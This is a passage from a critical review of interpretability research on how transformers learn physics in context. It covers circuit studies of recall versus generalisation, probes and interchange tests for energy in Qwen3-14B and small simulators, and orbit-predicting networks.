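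Even with a task vector large enough to do otherwise, the same circuit still memorised when it was trained on few chains. The full transformer behaved similarly when its second attention layer was forced to average over the whole sequence. With a wide enough residual stream, it went through all four strategies without an induction head.

Researchers therefore cannot tell from a circuit's structure whether a network is recalling or generalising. The same blocks, connected in the same way, can retrieve a stored table or estimate a new one, depending on how the network was trained. A task vector for "mass on a spring" in a language model might point to a stored solution, or it might contain constants that the model had just estimated from the digits.

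### Strategies that share parts

Circuits can also help each other develop. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers without feedforward blocks on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled characters and then a third to label, which always matched one of the first two. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise all 12,800 pairings.

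To see which it did, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the network followed the prompt and gave the swapped label. Later it gave the label from training, but it still depended on the prompt. It chose correctly between the two labels 98.7% of the time when the correct label was present but attached to the wrong character, and did barely better than chance when that label was missing. Its final strategy needed both recall and the prompt, because it used stored pairings to pick out a label in the prompt.

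The second attention layer hardly changed during this switch. Singh and colleagues took that layer from the end of training, inserted it into earlier versions of the network, and found that those versions behaved almost as before. The first layer changed instead, as its heads stopped attending to the previous item and began attending to the current position.

The shared layer also made the early strategy easier to learn. When the researchers shuffled the pairings from prompt to prompt, so that only copying could work, the network struggled to learn. It learned quickly once they gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up relying on stored pairings. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". Here the two strategies are different computations that develop differently during training, but they share components, and the development of one depends on the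 other.

### Two ways of using the same prompt

Daniels and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, found a much cleaner division in a setting closer to physics. Each of their systems has a state of five numbers, and a fixed rotation or reflection U gives the next state:

x(t+1) = U · x(t)

Each number therefore oscillates, much like the positions of connected masses. A prompt contains stretches of several such series, and a label marks the start of each stretch. The labels change from prompt to prompt. At some point an earlier label reappears, and its series continues from where it stopped.

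The network can predict the first state after the label only by using the label to find the right series. It can predict later states without the label, by matching the latest state to the earlier series it continues. Its predictions of later states improved early in training, while its prediction of the first state improved suddenly, after about 15 to 25 million training examples.

Two experiments show that the network used different information for its first prediction after the label than for later ones. When the researchers replaced the label with that of another series in the prompt, the first prediction went badly wrong, but later predictions were almost unaffected. They also constructed prompts in which every series would reach the same state just after the label, so that only the label identified which series was continuing. The network predicted the shared state well but failed on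 the next one, with a typical squared error near 1 instead of about 0.01. It did not use the label for this second prediction, although it had just used it for the first.

The researchers then searched for the smallest set of connections that could make each prediction:

| | Connections | Error on first state | Error on second state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 32,936 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Circuit for the first state | 200 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
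| Circuit for the second state | 40 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The two circuits had no connections in common, but this is weak evidence that they are separate, because two random sets of 200 and 40 connections out of 32,936 would also have no overlap about 78% of the time. The errors are better evidence, since each circuit performs its own task fairly well and the other task badly. But both circuits are about five times less accurate than the full network, so the network must also use other connections, and the two tasks might share some of those. Daniels and colleagues also ran the search on an earlier network, with a single arrangement of test prompts.

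The two mechanisms are not fully separate in behaviour either. Late in training, a label new to the prompt disrupted later predictions too, as if the network had begun to treat the continuing series as a new one.

Both mechanisms depend on the prompt. The test systems were new, so the network could not have stored their rotations, and it had to learn from the prompt what each label meant. Training supplied the ability to fit rotations and to use labels. The study is good evidence that a network can have separate mechanisms for predicting motion, but it does not show that one relies on stored knowledge and the other on the prompt. Researchers who find two circuits therefore still need to determine what each one takes from the weights.

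### Attention heads in language models

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads (2022)* argued that induction heads account for much of in-context learning, partly because removing them from small models reduced it. The paper also warned that the effects of removing several heads do not simply add up. Sternberg's test is therefore hard to apply, because it needs a known rule for how contributions combine.

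Another candidate, found soon afterwards, was a set of heads that produce a function vector, a kind of task vector. Researchers can extract this vector from prompts with examples and add it to a run without useful examples, and the model then performs the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared both kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. However, heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score well above average on the other.

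Because of this correlation, the researchers removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads harmed accuracy on tasks with examples no more than removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads harmed it considerably. On a different measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, removing induction heads did more harm in most of the models. Earlier studies had called both measures "in-context learning", which explains much of their disagreement.

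This looks like a double dissociation, which is reasonable evidence for different components. But the two are connected in training. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads early in training and changed later, and Yin and Steinhardt never saw the opposite change. They speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

Yang and colleagues instead divided heads into those for task recognition and those for task learning. In their analysis, recognition heads push the residual stream towards the set of possible labels, and learning heads turn it towards the correct label within that set. Induction heads mostly belonged with the recognition heads. The top 10% of induction heads ranked on average at about the top 20% for recognition, but only at about the top 50% for learning. However, the formula for the learning score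 divides by the recognition score, so a head that scores high on one tends to score lower on the other. Some of the separation may come from this definition, and the experiments that remove or add the heads' outputs are more convincing than the rankings.

The most complete circuit so far shows how a model can combine stored knowledge with information from the prompt. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The prompts paired sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after pleasant scenes and "bar" after unpleasant ones. About twenty attention heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at its label. For a new sentence, about ninety later heads attend to labels whose stored class matches the sentence's class, and copy them. These later heads work like induction heads, except that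 they match classes instead of exact tokens.

Interventions can affect the two kinds of information separately. Swapping the labels affected the answer through the part of the activation that later heads copy, while replacing a sentence with one of the opposite class affected it through the part that those heads match against. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect. As in Pan and colleagues' tests with arbitrary symbols, the model learns the concept in training and gets its link to a label from the prompt. The answer needs both, and the model combines them in the activations at a single token.

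When Gao and Gao used meaningful words as labels, the circuit carried the examples' influence on the answer, while the influence of the words' ordinary meanings came from outside it. This is probably the closest a language model comes to having separate components for the prompt and for stored associations. The separation is incomplete, because both influences contribute to the same answer and the circuit for the examples itself relies on stored concepts.

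*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models (2025)* compares recall with reasoning more directly and supports the same conclusion. It reports that disabling recall circuits in Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models reduced factual accuracy by up to 15% and left reasoning intact, while disabling reasoning circuits impaired multi-step inference to a similar degree. It calls the two processes "partially distinct". But the paper compares different tasks, so it has the weaknesses that Sternberg describes, and its multi-step language puzzles differ from estimating a constant from a series of numbers.

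### From small networks to models trained on text

Language models have the same basic kinds of circuit as the small networks. They have induction heads and task vectors, which change the task a model performs when researchers move them from one prompt to another. Separate circuits can also work on the same answer, as they can in the small networks. Gao and Gao found this in models trained on ordinary text.

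The thresholds of 94 and 7,000 do not carry over to a model like Qwen3-14B. They come from chains of ten states and a network whose residual stream holds 64 numbers per token, against 5,120 in Qwen3-14B. The first threshold also rose tenfold when memorising became easier. Nobody can say what K is for ordinary text, because a mechanics problem, a table of tides and a story about a falling apple do not divide into a countable list of tasks.

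The boundaries between circuits are also likely to blur in larger models. In the two-layer networks, each block has an identifiable job. In the larger models, Gao and Gao found that removing six of the heads that write the class did no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers, because the work is spread over so many heads. An ablation may therefore remove part of the relevant circuit without changing the model's forecasts.

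The language-model findings also may not extend to physics, because those studies used labels, words and short answers. A circuit that matches a sentence's class to a label does not calculate the next position of a mass. The network that Daniels and colleagues studied predicts continuous motion, but it had only 2.4 million weights and was not trained on textbooks, so it could not have had a separate circuit for textbook physics.

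## Energy inside a language model: readable, but is it used?

Unlike the small networks in the circuit studies, Qwen3-14B was almost certainly trained on text about masses on springs. Song and colleagues could therefore look for a quantity from physics textbooks in its activations while it forecast from numbers. They chose energy because it appears nowhere in the prompt and a model that tracked it would seem to be doing more than continuing a pattern of digits.

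Their paper first appeared in August 2025, and they have since rewritten it. They report that some of the model's activations correlate with energy and that these activations affect the forecast, but both claims are harder to establish than they look.

### Correlations in the middle layers

The energy of the chain is the kinetic energy of its three masses plus the potential energy of its two springs:

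E = Σ ½ · m · v² + Σ ½ · k · (stretch)²

At every forecast step, the researchers recorded the residual stream in 11 of the model's 40 layers, at the separator just before the first digit of the third mass's position. They drew 500 series and kept 20 that the model forecast well and 20 on which it failed, mostly by repeating nearly the same position.

Song and colleagues pooled the 32 forecast steps of the 20 runs in a group and calculated how strongly each of the stream's 5,120 coordinates correlated with energy, ignoring the sign. They then reported the 30 highest correlations in each layer. These were fairly weak in the early layers, peaked around the middle, and then levelled off or declined slightly. They also rose gradually as the history grew from 32 to 512 steps. The researchers conclude that the model spontaneously forms representations aligned with physical concepts. The pattern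 across layers differed in two other language models, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, and the researchers can't yet say which design choice accounts for this.

Qwen3 gets only the positions of the masses, so it cannot determine the chain's energy from the prompt. Doubling every mass and the stiffness of every spring would double the energy without changing the motion. At best, the model could track something related to energy, such as how far the masses swing. It would need that information to forecast well, whether or not it has any concept of energy.

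### Twenty energies and 5,120 coordinates

The simulated chain has no friction, so its total energy stays the same throughout a run, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Pooling 32 steps from each of 20 runs therefore gives 640 pairs but only 20 different energies. For a coordinate h, the pooled correlation is

corr(h, E) = corr(run average of h, E) × (spread of the run averages / spread of h)

and the first factor depends on just 20 points.

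With 20 points, two unrelated quantities have a correlation above 0.59 about 0.6% of the time, or roughly 30 times in 5,120. So even if no coordinate were related to energy, the 30 highest correlations would range from about 0.59 to 0.74, provided each coordinate kept a steady value within each run. If the coordinates varied within runs, these correlations would be lower but not close to zero.

A random baseline can correct for this if it has the same structure as the energies. Song and colleagues compare energy with a random value "drawn at the same scale as E", but they don't say whether they drew one value for each run or a new one for each step. One value per run would reproduce the chance correlations above. A new value at every step would give 640 independent values, and the 30 highest chance correlations would be only about 0.11 to 0.15. Energy could then easily beat the baseline without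 any real connection to the activations.

The growth with longer histories has a similar problem. After 512 steps, one more position changes the history very little, so activations that summarise the history are probably steadier within a run than after 32 steps. That increases the second factor in the formula. If the share of a coordinate's variance explained by run averages rose from half to 95%, the factor would rise from 0.71 to 0.97, and correlations with any quantity fixed within a run, even a meaningless one, would grow by more than a third.

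Two parts of the evidence are less exposed to this problem. First, the researchers also calculated correlations with kinetic and potential energy, which change from step to step and so take many more values. Successive steps are very alike, though, so 640 pairs contain much less information than 640 independent ones would. Second, the failed runs are a useful control because they too provide 20 energies. But the model's forecasts go back into its context, so in a failed run its input for the third mass is a nearly flat series. If energy is less visible in those runs, that could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

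### Which activations the forecast depends on

Even a solid correlation would only make energy decodable. To find out whether the forecast depends on it, Song and colleagues estimated the influence of each coordinate from gradients. Let S be the log-probability that the model gives to the digits it writes for the third mass. The attribution of a coordinate h is

A = (∂S/∂h) · h

A is the rate at which S changes when one scales the coordinate h. If h is 2.0 and the gradient is 0.3, A is 0.6, so increasing h by 1% would raise S by about 0.006.

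The researchers ranked the coordinates in each layer by their correlation with energy and divided the ranking into groups of between 1 and 64 coordinates. They then fitted a line relating each group's average correlation to the size of its attribution. For energy, groups with higher correlations tended to have more influence on the digits. They did not find this pattern for the position of the third mass, and they take this difference as a sign that the energy signal is not just a copy of numbers in the prompt.

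This contrast is the most interesting result in the paper, but it has another possible explanation. Total energy stays constant within a run, while position changes. Ranking coordinates by their correlation with energy therefore favours those that hold steady during a run and differ between runs. Such coordinates might encode the frequency or size of the oscillation, which would make them important to the forecast. If so, ranking coordinates by their correlation with a random number fixed for each run might produce the same pattern, which would be easy to test.

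The main analysis also leaves out the 10% of groups with the highest attributions, to limit the effect of extreme values. These groups seem to matter most to the forecast, though the researchers also show the results with them included.

A more basic limitation is that gradients describe the effect of a tiny change to one coordinate. A single coordinate usually contributes to many signals, and its influence may come from any of them. Song and colleagues did not steer the model, which would mean pushing the energy signal up or down and checking whether the forecast changed accordingly.

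The first version of their paper came closer to a causal test. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of features (10,240 here), only some of which are active at a time. When the researchers deleted the features that correlated most with energy, errors in the next 16 forecast steps grew. For masses on springs, this happened with histories of 256, 512 and 1,024 steps. For three pendulums joined by springs, the deletion did more harm with longer histories, where the features were also more strongly related to kinetic energy. In that version, the researchers gave the model only numbers, without instructions, so no description of the system could have triggered recall.

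The researchers compared forecast errors with and without the deletion, but deleting almost any active features could make a forecast worse. Their comparison doesn't show whether deleting unrelated features would have done as much harm. The rewritten paper relies mainly on raw activations, partly because autoencoders reproduce activations imperfectly and even a small disturbance can change a digit. The same problem applies to the researchers' earlier deletions.

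The first version also rescaled every series by its own range to run from roughly 0.2 to 1, which removed the size of the swings from the prompt. Energy depends heavily on that size, so a strong correlation with total energy is harder to explain by the model's use of physics.

### What an energy signal could decide

Even if the activations encode energy and the forecast uses it, that would not show whether the model recalled the physics or inferred it. The current prompt names the system, so the model could retrieve the textbook formula for energy and fill in its own estimates of the variables. It might also arrive at a similar summary from the digits alone. Either way, the model has to get the energy of a particular run from the prompt, and its tendency to compute energy has to come from training.

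The growth of the correlations with context fits every account of in-context learning. A longer history could help the model to recognise the system, to fit its constants, or to do both at once, as a single Bayesian predictor does. For example, suppose such a predictor estimates a quantity that is fixed within each run and has a variance of 1 across runs, using readings with a noise variance of 64. After n readings, the correlation between its best estimate and the true value is

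√(1 / (1 + 64/n))

This is 0.58 after 32 readings, 0.82 after 128 and 0.94 after 512, so the signal strengthens gradually without any change of method.

A model can also rely on energy conservation without representing the energy. In the family of second-order rules described earlier, conservation requires only that C, the constant that multiplies the position before last, be −1. If training has biased a model towards that value, the model uses the conservation law at every step, but its activations need not contain a value for the energy. A model could therefore have learned the law even if a search of its activations finds no such value.

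### A quantity that is readable and unused

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, directly tested whether a network causally uses a quantity that can be decoded from it. They trained about a hundred small networks on simple physical systems. In their main example, a network receives a pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω and predicts their values a moment later.

They first fitted a linear probe for energy. The probe's weights, scaled to length one, define a direction û in the network's activations. They then took the activations for one state of the pendulum, s, and replaced only their component along û with the component from another state, s′, called the donor:

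h_new = h(s) + û · [⟨û, h(s′)⟩ − ⟨û, h(s)⟩]

The angle brackets stand for the component of the activations along û. If this component is 2.0 for a gentle swing and 5.0 for a vigorous one, the edit raises 2.0 to 5.0 and leaves everything perpendicular to û unchanged. The rest of the network then runs on the edited activations.

Liao and Cao repeated this for many pairs of states and calculated what they call the transfer correlation:

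τ = corr(change in output, donor's energy − original energy)

A τ near 0 means that the output ignores the edit, and a τ near 1 means that it follows the donor's energy.

The probe read energy almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction explains.) But τ was −0.01, and the edit had less effect than the same edit along a random direction. The network's activations contained the energy, but its forecast did not depend on that direction. This makes sense, because over a short time step Δt the motion follows

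θ_next ≈ θ + ω · Δt

ω_next ≈ ω − g · sin θ · Δt

and neither equation contains the energy.

Liao and Cao then used the same activations to study an output for the pendulum's turning point, the largest angle it reaches. For a given pendulum, the turning point depends only on the energy. Editing the energy direction now changed the output as expected, with a τ of +0.97.

They found the same contrast in an electrical circuit, in orbiting bodies and in networks that read a window of past states. For energy and angular momentum, τ was within 0.05 of zero whenever the output was the next state, and ranged from 0.31 to 1.00 when the output was related to the conserved quantity.

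The contrast also appeared in Poseidon-B, a 158-million-weight network that other researchers trained to simulate fluids. On 512 simulated flows, a probe read kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but τ was +0.06 for the network's own prediction, compared with +0.85 for a readout of the energy.

Some of the reported figures don't fit this account. The summary table lists a wave as another case of readable but unused energy, with an R² of 0.99, but that figure comes from a network trained to output the energy. In the network trained to predict the wave's next state, the R² was only 0.13, so the energy was barely readable. For the momentum of two masses on a spring, the paper reports a τ of −1.02, which is impossible for a correlation. The pendulum result is more convincing because it rests on ten training runs and agrees with the equations of motion.

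### How much the interchange test can show

The positive results are weaker than the negative ones because they use an additional readout that Liao and Cao trained to output energy or something equivalent to it. Suppose this readout were simply the probe, with output w · h + b. Since û is w divided by its length, the edit would change the output by

w · h(s′) − w · h(s)

which is the difference between the probe's readings for the two states. With an R² near 1, this is almost exactly the difference in energy, so τ would be close to 1 by algebra alone. The actual readout is a separate small network, but it has nearly the same job. Its success shows that a new component can extract energy from the activations, and the probe had already shown that.

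Liao and Cao say that the training objective determines whether a network uses a conserved quantity. That may well be true, but testing it means training whole networks on different objectives and comparing them. The wave example makes this comparison, and there the objective changed whether energy was readable at all.

They also propose a rule for predicting when an edit will affect the next state. Editing momentum changes the output because momentum is a weighted sum of the predicted velocities. Energy depends on the squares of the velocities, so editing it should have little effect. Their main evidence is that τ went from −1.02 to +0.60 when they replaced the output with a nonlinear function of momentum. But the new output is again a readout trained on the quantity in question, so the change in τ has the same ambiguity.

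The negative results have a different weakness. A network may store a quantity in several directions, in which case later layers can get it from copies that the edit left alone. Liao and Cao estimate that the rest of the network restored between 76% and 99.9% of what an edit had changed. They also varied the width of a pendulum network whose output was energy-related, so that it needed the energy to do its job:

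| Hidden units | Probe's R² | τ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | +0.36 |
| 8 | 0.97 | +0.61 |
| 16 | 0.98 | +0.70 |
| 32 | 0.98 | +0.37 |
| 64 | 0.98 | +0.19 |

In a network with 64 units, the test nearly missed a quantity that the output certainly required. In the pendulum network that predicts the next state, editing as many as 16 energy-related directions together had no more effect than random edits. This is fairly good evidence that extra copies of energy were not hiding an effect in that network, but Qwen3's much wider residual stream leaves far more room for copies.

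Editing a single direction in a model's activations can be misleading, as experiments on large video models show. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) fitted a probe for the direction a ball was rolling, removed the part of the activations that the probe used, and fitted another probe to what remained. They could repeat this about 40 to 50 times before the probes stopped working. When they edited a single probe's direction to make the ball appear to roll at a chosen angle, the angle they read from the activations was still wrong by more than 80°, compared with an average of 90° for random guessing. Editing all the directions together reduced the error to less than half a degree.

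Both figures come from probe readings taken after an edit, not from the model's predictions. They therefore don't show that the model uses the ball's direction, but they do show that a failed edit to one direction is poor evidence that a model ignores a quantity.

The pendulum networks also had an easier task than Qwen3. A network that receives the full state of a pendulum can predict the next step from that alone, which makes energy redundant. Liao and Cao call this the "worst-case objective" for finding a conserved quantity that a network uses. Qwen3 receives only positions, so it has to work out the velocities from successive readings and estimate the constants of each new chain.

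Liao and Cao's networks with a window of past states still did not use the energy direction (τ = +0.02). But the pendulum's constants never changed, so training could store them in the weights. Liao and Cao also tested only one time step, whereas Qwen3 forecasts 32, and its errors feed back into the context. Over that many steps, an energy estimate could help by keeping the oscillation from growing or dying out.

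The experiment is therefore a strong reason not to infer use from a correlation, but weak evidence that Qwen3 ignores energy.

Liao and Cao also argue that their test predicts which networks will fail on unfamiliar data. They took 12 networks trained on a task with a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in training but not on new data. A probe read the relevant quantity with an R² of 1.00 in all 12. The researchers then calculated τ for the trained readout minus τ for the network's own output. This difference averaged −0.13 in networks that relied on the shortcut, whose accuracy on new data was 0.14, and +0.66 in the others, whose accuracy was 1.00. Across the 12 networks, the difference had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy.

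This is a useful warning about probes, because anyone relying on them would have approved all 12 networks, including the six that failed. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the networks form two tight groups of six, and any measure that separates two such groups has a correlation near 1 with accuracy. It is still unknown whether the test could rank networks that rely on a shortcut to different degrees.

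### Edits that change physical outputs

Other experiments have changed a model's output by editing a physical feature. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports one on models that generate video. The researchers fitted a probe to tell whether a ball would roll left or right, then pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model generated a clip. They used only starting points from which the ball normally rolled left. Pushing towards "left" never reversed the ball's direction, while pushing towards "right" reversed it in some clips from every model tested, more often than asking for rightward motion in the prompt did.

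*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) used a similar method on VideoMAE, a model that encodes videos. Adding a probe's direction to the activations made the model judge events as more or less physically plausible, depending on the sign. The effect appeared only in a group of middle layers.

A single direction can also steer the predictions of models trained on physical simulations. In *Physics Steering* (2025), researchers averaged the activations of a model called Walrus over each of two sets of simulations, then added the difference between the averages during new predictions to steer them towards a physical feature. Joseph and colleagues, who needed dozens of directions for a rolling ball, contrast their result with the success of such simple edits. They suggest that the training data and objective determine which kind of representation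 a model develops.

These results don't contradict the pendulum experiment. The direction of a rolling ball is visible in the video a model generates, so a signal for it has an obvious use. Energy is different because a model can predict the next position without it.

Even when a quantity affects the output, it may matter most at a different layer from the one where it is easiest to read. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), researchers added noise to each of the 30 blocks of a video model in turn, using 180 physically plausible scenes. The model was most sensitive to noise in the early blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5, but physical information was easiest to read at intermediate depth. The peak that Song and colleagues found in the middle layers of Qwen3 may likewise be weak evidence of where energy affects the forecast, if it does so at all.

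Interventions can also damage one physical ability more than another. Joseph and colleagues stopped attention heads in a group of early-to-middle layers from attending to nearby parts of the video. With one setting, the R² for the ball's direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while the accuracy of a probe that distinguished possible from impossible events fell from 78% to 62%. Blocking attention only to nearby moments, over a longer range, left the R² for direction at 0.83 but reduced the other probe's accuracy to 52%, about the level of chance. Neither intervention did much harm to object recognition in still images. This double dissociation has the usual limitations, but the two abilities also relied on activation directions that overlapped no more than random ones would. These results count against the idea that these models use a single set of physical variables for every task.

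*Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, a July 2026 study of Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it, provides the evidence closest to textbook physics in a language model. On 72 prompts, the model's activations seemed organised by physical mechanism, but a closer check found that simple comparisons between numbers explained the pattern equally well. The same problem could affect correlations with energy.

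The researchers then compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for the direction of a physical change, such as an increase or a decrease. The difference between the two sets of activations had the right sign for 39 of 40 laws in which the direction mattered. Control tests based on wording scored close to chance. Keeping the rest of the prompt the same removes many of the accidental similarities that make a plain correlation hard to interpret.

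They also intervened on the activations, and in all 12 matched cases they could shift the model's answer towards or away from the physically appropriate one. The effect of patching in activations from a prompt with the opposite change transferred to other mechanisms and answer formats. This is good evidence that the model uses internal information about physical relationships when it answers. However, a patch that works across mechanisms may carry a general signal that something should go up or down, not knowledge of a particular law. The model also chose between engineering outcomes described in words, which doesn't require calculating the next number in a series.

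## Models trained on trajectories alone

Qwen3 and Gemma were almost certainly trained on physics texts, so any physics encoded in their activations could come from those texts. Researchers can rule this out by training a transformer only on simulated motion. Such a network can't have learned the inverse-square law from a book, because its training data contain only numbers. But whatever it learns about motion from those numbers is still stored knowledge, and it serves as the network's prior when a new trajectory begins.

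### How small networks predict an oscillator

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on the harmonic oscillator. Each network received a series of positions and velocities and predicted the next pair. The frequency, time step and starting point varied between series, so the network had to infer what it needed from the past motion in its context, which served as the prompt.

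The researchers wanted to know what method of calculation the networks used. They reasoned that a method usually relies on some quantity that is neither input nor output. To predict y = w · x from examples, for instance, a network might first estimate w. They proposed four criteria for saying that a network uses a method:

1. A probe can read the method's quantity from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the quantity better also predict better.
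3. The quantity explains almost all the variation in some part of the activations.
4. Changing the quantity inside the network changes the output as the method says it should.

Kantamneni and colleagues count the third criterion as weak causal evidence, because it's unclear why a network would devote activations to a quantity it didn't use. But a network can encode a quantity without using it, as Liao and Cao found with energy, so only the fourth criterion really tests use.

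For an oscillator with frequency ω and time step Δt, the exact rule is

x_next = cos(ωΔt) · x + (sin(ωΔt) / ω) · v

v_next = −ω · sin(ωΔt) · x + cos(ωΔt) · v

The four coefficients form a matrix called the matrix exponential. In the earlier spring example, cos(ωΔt) is 0.980, so a mass released from rest at 1.000 is at 0.980 one step later. Kantamneni and colleagues compared this method with two approximate ones. A Taylor expansion replaces the sines and cosines with a few powers of the time step, and a linear multistep method combines rates of change from several past moments.

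| | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best R² of a probe | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 44% | 44% | 72% |

For the last row, the researchers replaced part of a network's activations with values calculated only from the method's quantity, then checked whether the network could still forecast. In two networks, they also calculated these values for a different time step. The matrix exponential again worked best for making the networks predict as if the series had that step.

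This is fairly good evidence that the networks estimate something like the matrix. However, the comparison favoured the matrix exponential, because the time steps lasted up to a full cycle and the other two methods are accurate only for short steps. It also left out the earlier spring rule, x(t+1) = c · x(t) − x(t−1), whose constant is twice an entry of the matrix. A network that used this rule could therefore pass some of the same tests. With friction, the best R² for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54 and the share of variation explained fell to 0.16. Kantamneni and colleagues are cautious about how far their finding extends.

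If the finding is right, the networks learned the form of the rule in training and inferred its coefficients from the context. They also predicted well at frequencies outside the training range, but this test may have been easier than it sounds, because each time step in training was a random fraction of a cycle. If the test time steps were chosen the same way, ωΔt covered the same range as in training, and only the conversion between position and velocity was new.

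Part of a network's bias about motion comes from its design. An attention head computes a weighted average with weights that are never negative. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) show in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* that a head on its own therefore cannot represent rules that add some past values and subtract others. The spring rule is one of these, since it multiplies the latest position by 1.960 and subtracts the one before. A lone head smooths out the oscillation instead. The residual stream can correct this for a single known spring, because it adds the current position to the head's output.

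### A network that predicts orbits

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that applies far beyond the planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each system had up to ten planets, which were attracted by their star but not by one another. The network received only positions, with each coordinate sorted into one of 7,000 bins.

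The model's predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to find out what explained this accuracy. They retrain the network on a small new task and study how it extrapolates, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activations. No learner can do well on every possible task, so the functions a network tends to learn from little data reveal its bias.

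Let m_D(x) be the retrained network's prediction for input x after it has learned from a small dataset D. For any two inputs, the researchers calculate

I(x_i, x_j) = − min_h average over D of loss( h(m_D(x_i)), m_D(x_j) )

The function h can translate one prediction into the other. In the orbit experiment it does nothing and the loss is a squared difference, so the formula becomes

I(x_i, x_j) = − average over D of ( m_D(x_i) − m_D(x_j) )²

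This is zero if the network always makes the same prediction for both inputs, and it becomes more negative as the predictions diverge. The researchers calculate the same number, I*, for an "oracle", a simple model that gets the masses, relative positions and relative velocities directly. They then compare the two:

IB(a, b) = average of I(x_i, x_j) over pairs with a ≤ I*(x_i, x_j) ≤ b

For example, if pairs of planets have such similar states that the oracle's predictions for the two planets typically differ by 0.1, I* is −0.01. If the network's predictions for the same pairs typically differ by 1, its IB is −1, and it must be extrapolating from something other than the Newtonian state. A network that used the state as the oracle does would have an IB close to I* in every range.

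Vafa and colleagues retrained the network on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with outputs that were linear functions of the state. The results were far from the oracle's. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They also tested the network on Newton's law of gravitation. After they retrained it on 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and analysed its predictions with symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples, which they call galaxies, produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the second mass. For a simple model that compared each case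 with the two most similar known states, the same search found F ∝ m₁m₂/r² every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But each of the five galaxies was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and a single retrained network made all the predictions. If those predictions followed no simple formula, a search restricted to short formulas could easily return a different, poorly fitting one for each draw. The result is good evidence that the network had not learned Newton's law, but it only weakly supports the claim that the network had learned several other laws.

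A light planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the planet's positions contain almost no information about that mass, although the force is proportional to it. This could make the test unfair, but two of the experiments largely answer that objection. For our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the masses no longer mattered. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and it did about as badly, even though the bodies' distances from the common centre they circle reveal the ratio of their masses.

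A more important limitation, at least for in-context learning, is that the inductive bias probe changes the weights. It measures what the network learns easily in further training, which may differ from what it infers from a context with its weights fixed. The original network predicted new orbits so well that it must have had a strong prior about them, but that prior concerned where planets go next and did not carry over to forces.

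The same researchers found something similar in the board game Othello. They took a network trained to predict legal moves and retrained it to reconstruct the board. When it got the board wrong, its version often still allowed the same next moves as the true one. The network seems to have learned as much about the game as it needed to predict the next move.

### Giving the task to language models

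Language models are trained on text that includes Newton's law, so Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force experiment on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, without retraining them. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, described it as orbiting a sun at the origin, and gave an "outcome" for ten of the positions. The outcomes were the strengths of the gravitational force, but the prompt did not label them as such. The models had to predict the remaining outcomes for five solar systems.

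Within one system the masses never change, so the outcome is a constant divided by r², and a single known value is enough to find the constant. In one prompt, the outcome is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). There r² is about 728, so the constant is about 0.0212. At the planet's last position, (−20.28, −15.66), r² is about 657, so the outcome should be about 0.0000323.

Most of the models' predictions were poor. The formulas found by symbolic regression were simpler than those for the orbit network, though Vafa and colleagues note that differences between the two experiments may explain this. The models had the textbook law in their weights and enough data in the prompt to apply it, so stored knowledge is of little use when a model fails to recognise where it applies. But the experiment cannot rule out that the models instead had trouble writing out 450 numbers in one answer.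 The experiment also dates from 2025, and the agents that now solve research problems in theoretical physics may well do better.

### Newton or Kepler from the same kind of data

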